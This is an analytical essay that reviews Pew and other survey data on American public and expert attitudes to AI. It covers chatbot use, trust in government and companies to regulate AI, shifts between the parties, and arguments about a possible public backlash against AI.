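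The trend over time doesn't support the simple version of his idea either. Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while overall concern hardly changed. However, the two surveys asked about use differently. In 2024, Pew asked adults who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. The other two-thirds of adults mostly said no (38%) or had heard nothing about chatbots (28%), according to Pew Research Center (2026). In 2026, Pew asked everyone whether they use chatbots. Someone who had tried one once and given up would have counted in 2024 but perhaps not in 2026, so the new wording could have made the increase look smaller. ChatGPT use rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026 with a similar change of wording, which also suggests that most of the growth is real.

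None of this disproves Wiblin's idea, because separate surveys can't show how individuals' views change. Frequent users may be less worried because using AI reassured them, or they may use it often because it never worried them much. Experienced users may even be growing more anxious while relaxed newcomers keep the average down. Exposure to AI could have made under-30s more concerned, but they also became much more pessimistic about jobs in the same years.

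Wiblin said he would love to see Pew follow the same people as they go from occasional to daily use. Yam called the question interesting and said the result could go either way. Pew may already have some of the data from its American Trends Panel. Among members who answered the concern question in both 2024 and 2026, it could compare those who had started using chatbots in between with those who had not.

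## Shared distrust of AI regulation and its use in policy debates

AI experts and the public disagree about what AI will do, but in 2024 they were about equally doubtful that anyone would control it well. McClain and colleagues surveyed the public in August and the experts between August and October.

| Share who … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Worry more that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |
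| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI's use in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The first question asked people whether they worried more that regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. On the podcast, Wiblin said that 21% of the public worried it would go too far. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that 16% of the public and 21% of experts were undecided. They may have switched those two figures, because if 58% of the public worried that regulation would not go far enough and 21% that it would go too far, the remaining 21% were undecided.

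Yam told 80,000 Hours that neither the public nor experts have much confidence in government or industry to regulate AI. This is slightly imprecise, because Pew asked whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly, not whether they could regulate it. People can consistently want more regulation from a government they don't expect to do it well. One university expert told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all", but still thought regulating AI was very important.

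The agreement about personal control is weaker than it looks. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, report that 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 19% of the public. Many more of the public were unsure (26% against 4%). Leaving out the unsure, the shares who wanted more control were:

- Public: 55 / (55 + 19) ≈ 74%
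- Experts: 57 / (57 + 38) = 60%

It is also unclear what people want to control. They may want to switch off an AI feature, keep their data private or have a say in how their employer uses AI. One expert told Pew's interviewers about airport cameras that photograph travellers, and wondered what would happen to someone who refused but had a flight to catch. A policy essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, focuses more on workers losing control of their careers.

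The agreement about companies depends on which experts Pew asked. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at colleges and universities and 39% of those at private companies. Two-thirds of Pew's experts were academics, and an even split between the two groups would have lowered the experts' overall figure from 55% to about 50%.

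People in industry may trust companies more because they know them better or because they depend on them, and Pew's data can't separate these reasons. Still, 39% is a large share of insiders to express doubt. One company expert told Pew that responsibility counted for little when companies decided what to build and how fast to release it. The two groups of experts had similar views of the government.

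### What has changed since 2024

Kennedy and colleagues repeated the question and found that the share of the public who wanted more control had risen to 61% by June 2025. The unsure share had fallen from 26% to 21% and the comfortable share from 19% to 17%, so most of the increase probably came from people who had been undecided.

Confidence in the government has fallen a little. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of the public had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. The share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%, which accounts for the whole increase. The figure for companies was still 59%. Pew Research Center's detailed results show that the wording and answer options for both questions did not change between the two years.

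In earlier years, Pew defined AI in the survey's opening question, but it dropped the definition in 2026. This is unlikely to explain the fall in confidence, because answers about companies hardly changed.

A 2025 figure that seems to contradict this trend doesn't belong in the same series, because it comes from a different question. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 44% of adults trusted the US to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, while 47% had little or no trust. Pew asked about trust in "the U.S.", rather than confidence in the US government, and offered different answer options. On the confidence question, the share was only 29% in 2024 and 25% in 2026, even counting everyone with "some" confidence.

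The finding that 58% feared too little regulation dates from August 2024. Pew's published results from February 2026 don't include that question, although Pew held some questions back. The nearest substitute is a University of Pennsylvania survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*). That question is about what the government has already done, so comparing the two results can't show whether opinion has shifted. In February 2026, Pew also found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

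### Party differences

Yam said in September 2025 that AI seemed "a bit above the fray" of party politics, at least for now. The only party difference she mentioned was that Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI. Her figures came from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Pew's results since then look quite different. In the table, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

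| Share who … | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Worry more about too little regulation | August 2024 | 55% | 64% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government on AI | August 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies on AI | August 2024 | 60% | 59% |
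| | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Republicans and Democrats moved closer together in their concern about AI, but Republicans replaced Democrats as the party with more trust in the government to regulate it. This is probably because people trust a government more when their own party runs it. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and by March 54% of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew published that result after Yam's interview, so she was using the latest published figures, but the party difference she described had already reversed by the time the podcast came out in November.

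Democrats don't seem to have turned against regulation itself. In the same March 2025 survey, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than trusted the United States. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

These shifts are easy to miss in the totals. Democrats made up 49% of the adults in the February 2026 survey and Republicans 45%. If those shares were about the same in 2024, the two parties' changes should have moved the national figures by roughly:

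- Government: 0.49 × 20 − 0.45 × 9 ≈ 6 points
- Companies: 0.49 × 6 − 0.45 × 7 ≈ 0 points

The actual changes were 5 points and 0. The figure for companies stayed at 59% even though a new party gap of 12 points opened. A change of president explains this gap less directly. Perhaps people now associate AI companies with the Republican administration, though the party is also divided about them. Tech Brew (2025), a trade publication, describes the party's populist wing as increasingly at odds with its "Silicon Valley AI boosters".

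Yam's remark still holds fairly well for attitudes to AI itself, though Republicans and Democrats now differ more over whom they trust to manage AI than over whether they fear it. In February 2026, Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%) were almost equally likely to use chatbots. Democrats were only slightly more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (43% against 37%) or for themselves (33% against 29%). The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar difference from an Axios-Harris poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their career opportunities and wages.

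Wiblin found the lack of a strong party divide hopeful, because it suggested that people were judging AI pragmatically, from their own experience. Yam was more cautious, pointing out that AI was still new to policy debates, so the parties might not have taken sides yet.

### Will there be a techlash?

Wiblin argued that the AI companies' plans could conflict with public opinion. He said that many people at the leading companies expect AI to be improving itself within five years, and that until recently they talked openly about replacing almost all office workers. They imagine people handing more and more decisions to AI, and they want it to have a large role in schools and healthcare. Some companies also sell AI companions.

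Pew's respondents say they fear much of this. They worry about losing jobs, abilities and relationships, and they want more control over AI. Wiblin also noted that 51% of experts but only 13% of the public expected to trust AI with important decisions one day. He said that if the companies succeed, people may feel they are losing control and "might well want to stop it". He accepted that they might instead grow comfortable with AI if things went well.

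Yam declined to predict a techlash. She expected opinion to depend on events and news coverage that nobody could foresee, and she thought people might warm to AI, especially for its use in medical diagnosis and treatment. Someone whose bank used AI to catch a fraudulent card payment might also come to view it more favorably. But she thought people's desire for control was an enduring concern and saw no sign of it easing.

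Public opinion offers modest support for her hope about medicine. In 2024, medicine was the area where the public was most optimistic about AI, but by June 2026 people were evenly split on AI's effect on patients' health.

Wiblin's argument is weakest where it moves from worry to political action. People can dislike a technology and keep using it without demanding that anyone stop it. McClain and Park also found that general concern has barely risen since the interview, and the Foundation for American Innovation essay cites an August 2025 survey in which 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. But Wiblin was talking about what would happen if AI replaced people on a large scale, which none of these surveys can test.

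#### The internet, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Wiblin asked whether people are always nervous about new technology. Yam had looked up a Pew poll from 1999, in which 62% said they liked having access to so much information. Some people complained about slow connections or worried about privacy, but she found nothing like today's anxiety about AI. She thought a major reason was that people chose to go online, whereas they often don't choose to encounter AI.

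The 1999 result is a poor match for Pew's concern question, as Yam partly acknowledged when she called the comparison "apples and oranges". Asking whether people like having lots of information invites them to think of a benefit, while asking whether they are more concerned or excited explicitly raises the possibility of worry. The poll is reasonable evidence that people liked the early internet, but not of how much more they worry about AI.

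Wiblin had looked into two other technologies. As he understood it, Americans were more excited than concerned about nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, and opinion turned against it around the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. Genetic engineering made people uneasy from the start and still does, although it has become common. Yam wondered whether AI would have an event like Three Mile Island or one more like the moon landing.

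Nuclear power lost public support quickly, but unlike AI, it started out popular. Genetic engineering may be the closer parallel. If so, the public could stay uneasy about AI for decades while its use keeps spreading, and the collision Wiblin expects might never happen. Two or three historical cases are too few to show which outcome is more likely.

### How others have used the figures

There are few clear examples of people using these findings in policy arguments. The ones below come from an advocacy group, a company blog, a specialist blog and the trade press, though lawmakers and AI companies may also have cited the figures.

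BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, cites the 2024 figures on regulation in its blog post *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence’s Future, Pew Study Finds* and concludes that both groups "overwhelmingly prefer stricter oversight". Pew's question doesn't support that. People said which of two failures worried them more, without saying what rules they wanted, and majorities of 58% and 56% are not overwhelming. BABL AI also has an interest in stricter oversight because it sells audits.

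America's New Majority Project, an advocacy project, makes a more careful claim in *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*. It cites the rise in concern from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following year, and suggests that policies on privacy and other worries "could draw bipartisan support". The concern question doesn't mention privacy or any policy, so it is weak evidence for this. Pew's 2024 results are better evidence because majorities in both parties feared too little regulation.

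The party results have also caused confusion. IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026), a post on an intellectual property blog, cites the equal levels of concern in June 2025 but says there is less agreement on the "type and extent of regulation required". The 2025 surveys measured how far people trusted the US, the EU and China to regulate AI, not what kind of rules they wanted or how strict those rules should be. In 2024, when Pew did ask about the extent of regulation, the parties were only 9 points apart.

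The Next Web reported the 67% figure from February 2026 and suggested that the federal government's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI "appears to have registered with the public". Pew didn't ask people why they lacked confidence. Republicans also became more confident over the same period, which makes this explanation doubtful.

The dispute over state AI laws is the most concrete of these policy debates. Tech Brew, in its article about Pew's party results, notes that 99 senators voted in the summer of 2025 against a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. The vote is consistent with worry in both parties, but Pew's questions don't show what the public thought of the moratorium. Someone who fears too little regulation might want states to be free to act, or might prefer one strict federal law.

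Stanford's AI Index makes sounder use of Pew's 2024 figures. It cites them to compare expectations, which is exactly what those questions measured.

### What the questions leave out

Pew asked about AI regulation in general, without naming a bill, agency or rule. Someone who wants the government to go further might have deepfakes, job losses or dangerous AI systems in mind, and these would need very different laws. Pew also didn't mention possible downsides of regulation, such as slower medical research or higher prices. One expert at a nonprofit told Pew that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but that having no guardrails at all was "wild". Many members of the public may feel the same conflict, but asking whether they worry more about too much regulation or too little doesn't reveal how they would resolve it.

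Losing ground to China is an obvious possible downside of regulating AI. In 2026 Pew Research Center reported that 43% of Americans thought US leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters gave a similar result when the possible downside was American companies becoming less competitive. These results suggest that support for regulation holds even when it might make the US less competitive, though voters might answer differently if it could mean losing their own job or paying a higher bill.

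Pew's questions also don't measure how much AI matters to people when they vote. Someone can be worried about AI and still vote entirely on prices or immigration. To test Wiblin's argument, a pollster would need to ask people how AI ranks against those issues and whether they would change their vote over it. According to the Miami Herald (2026), the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Matt Levendusky said that concern about AI offered "real potential rewards to either party", but only if a party could convince the public that its approach was right. In the university's survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump.
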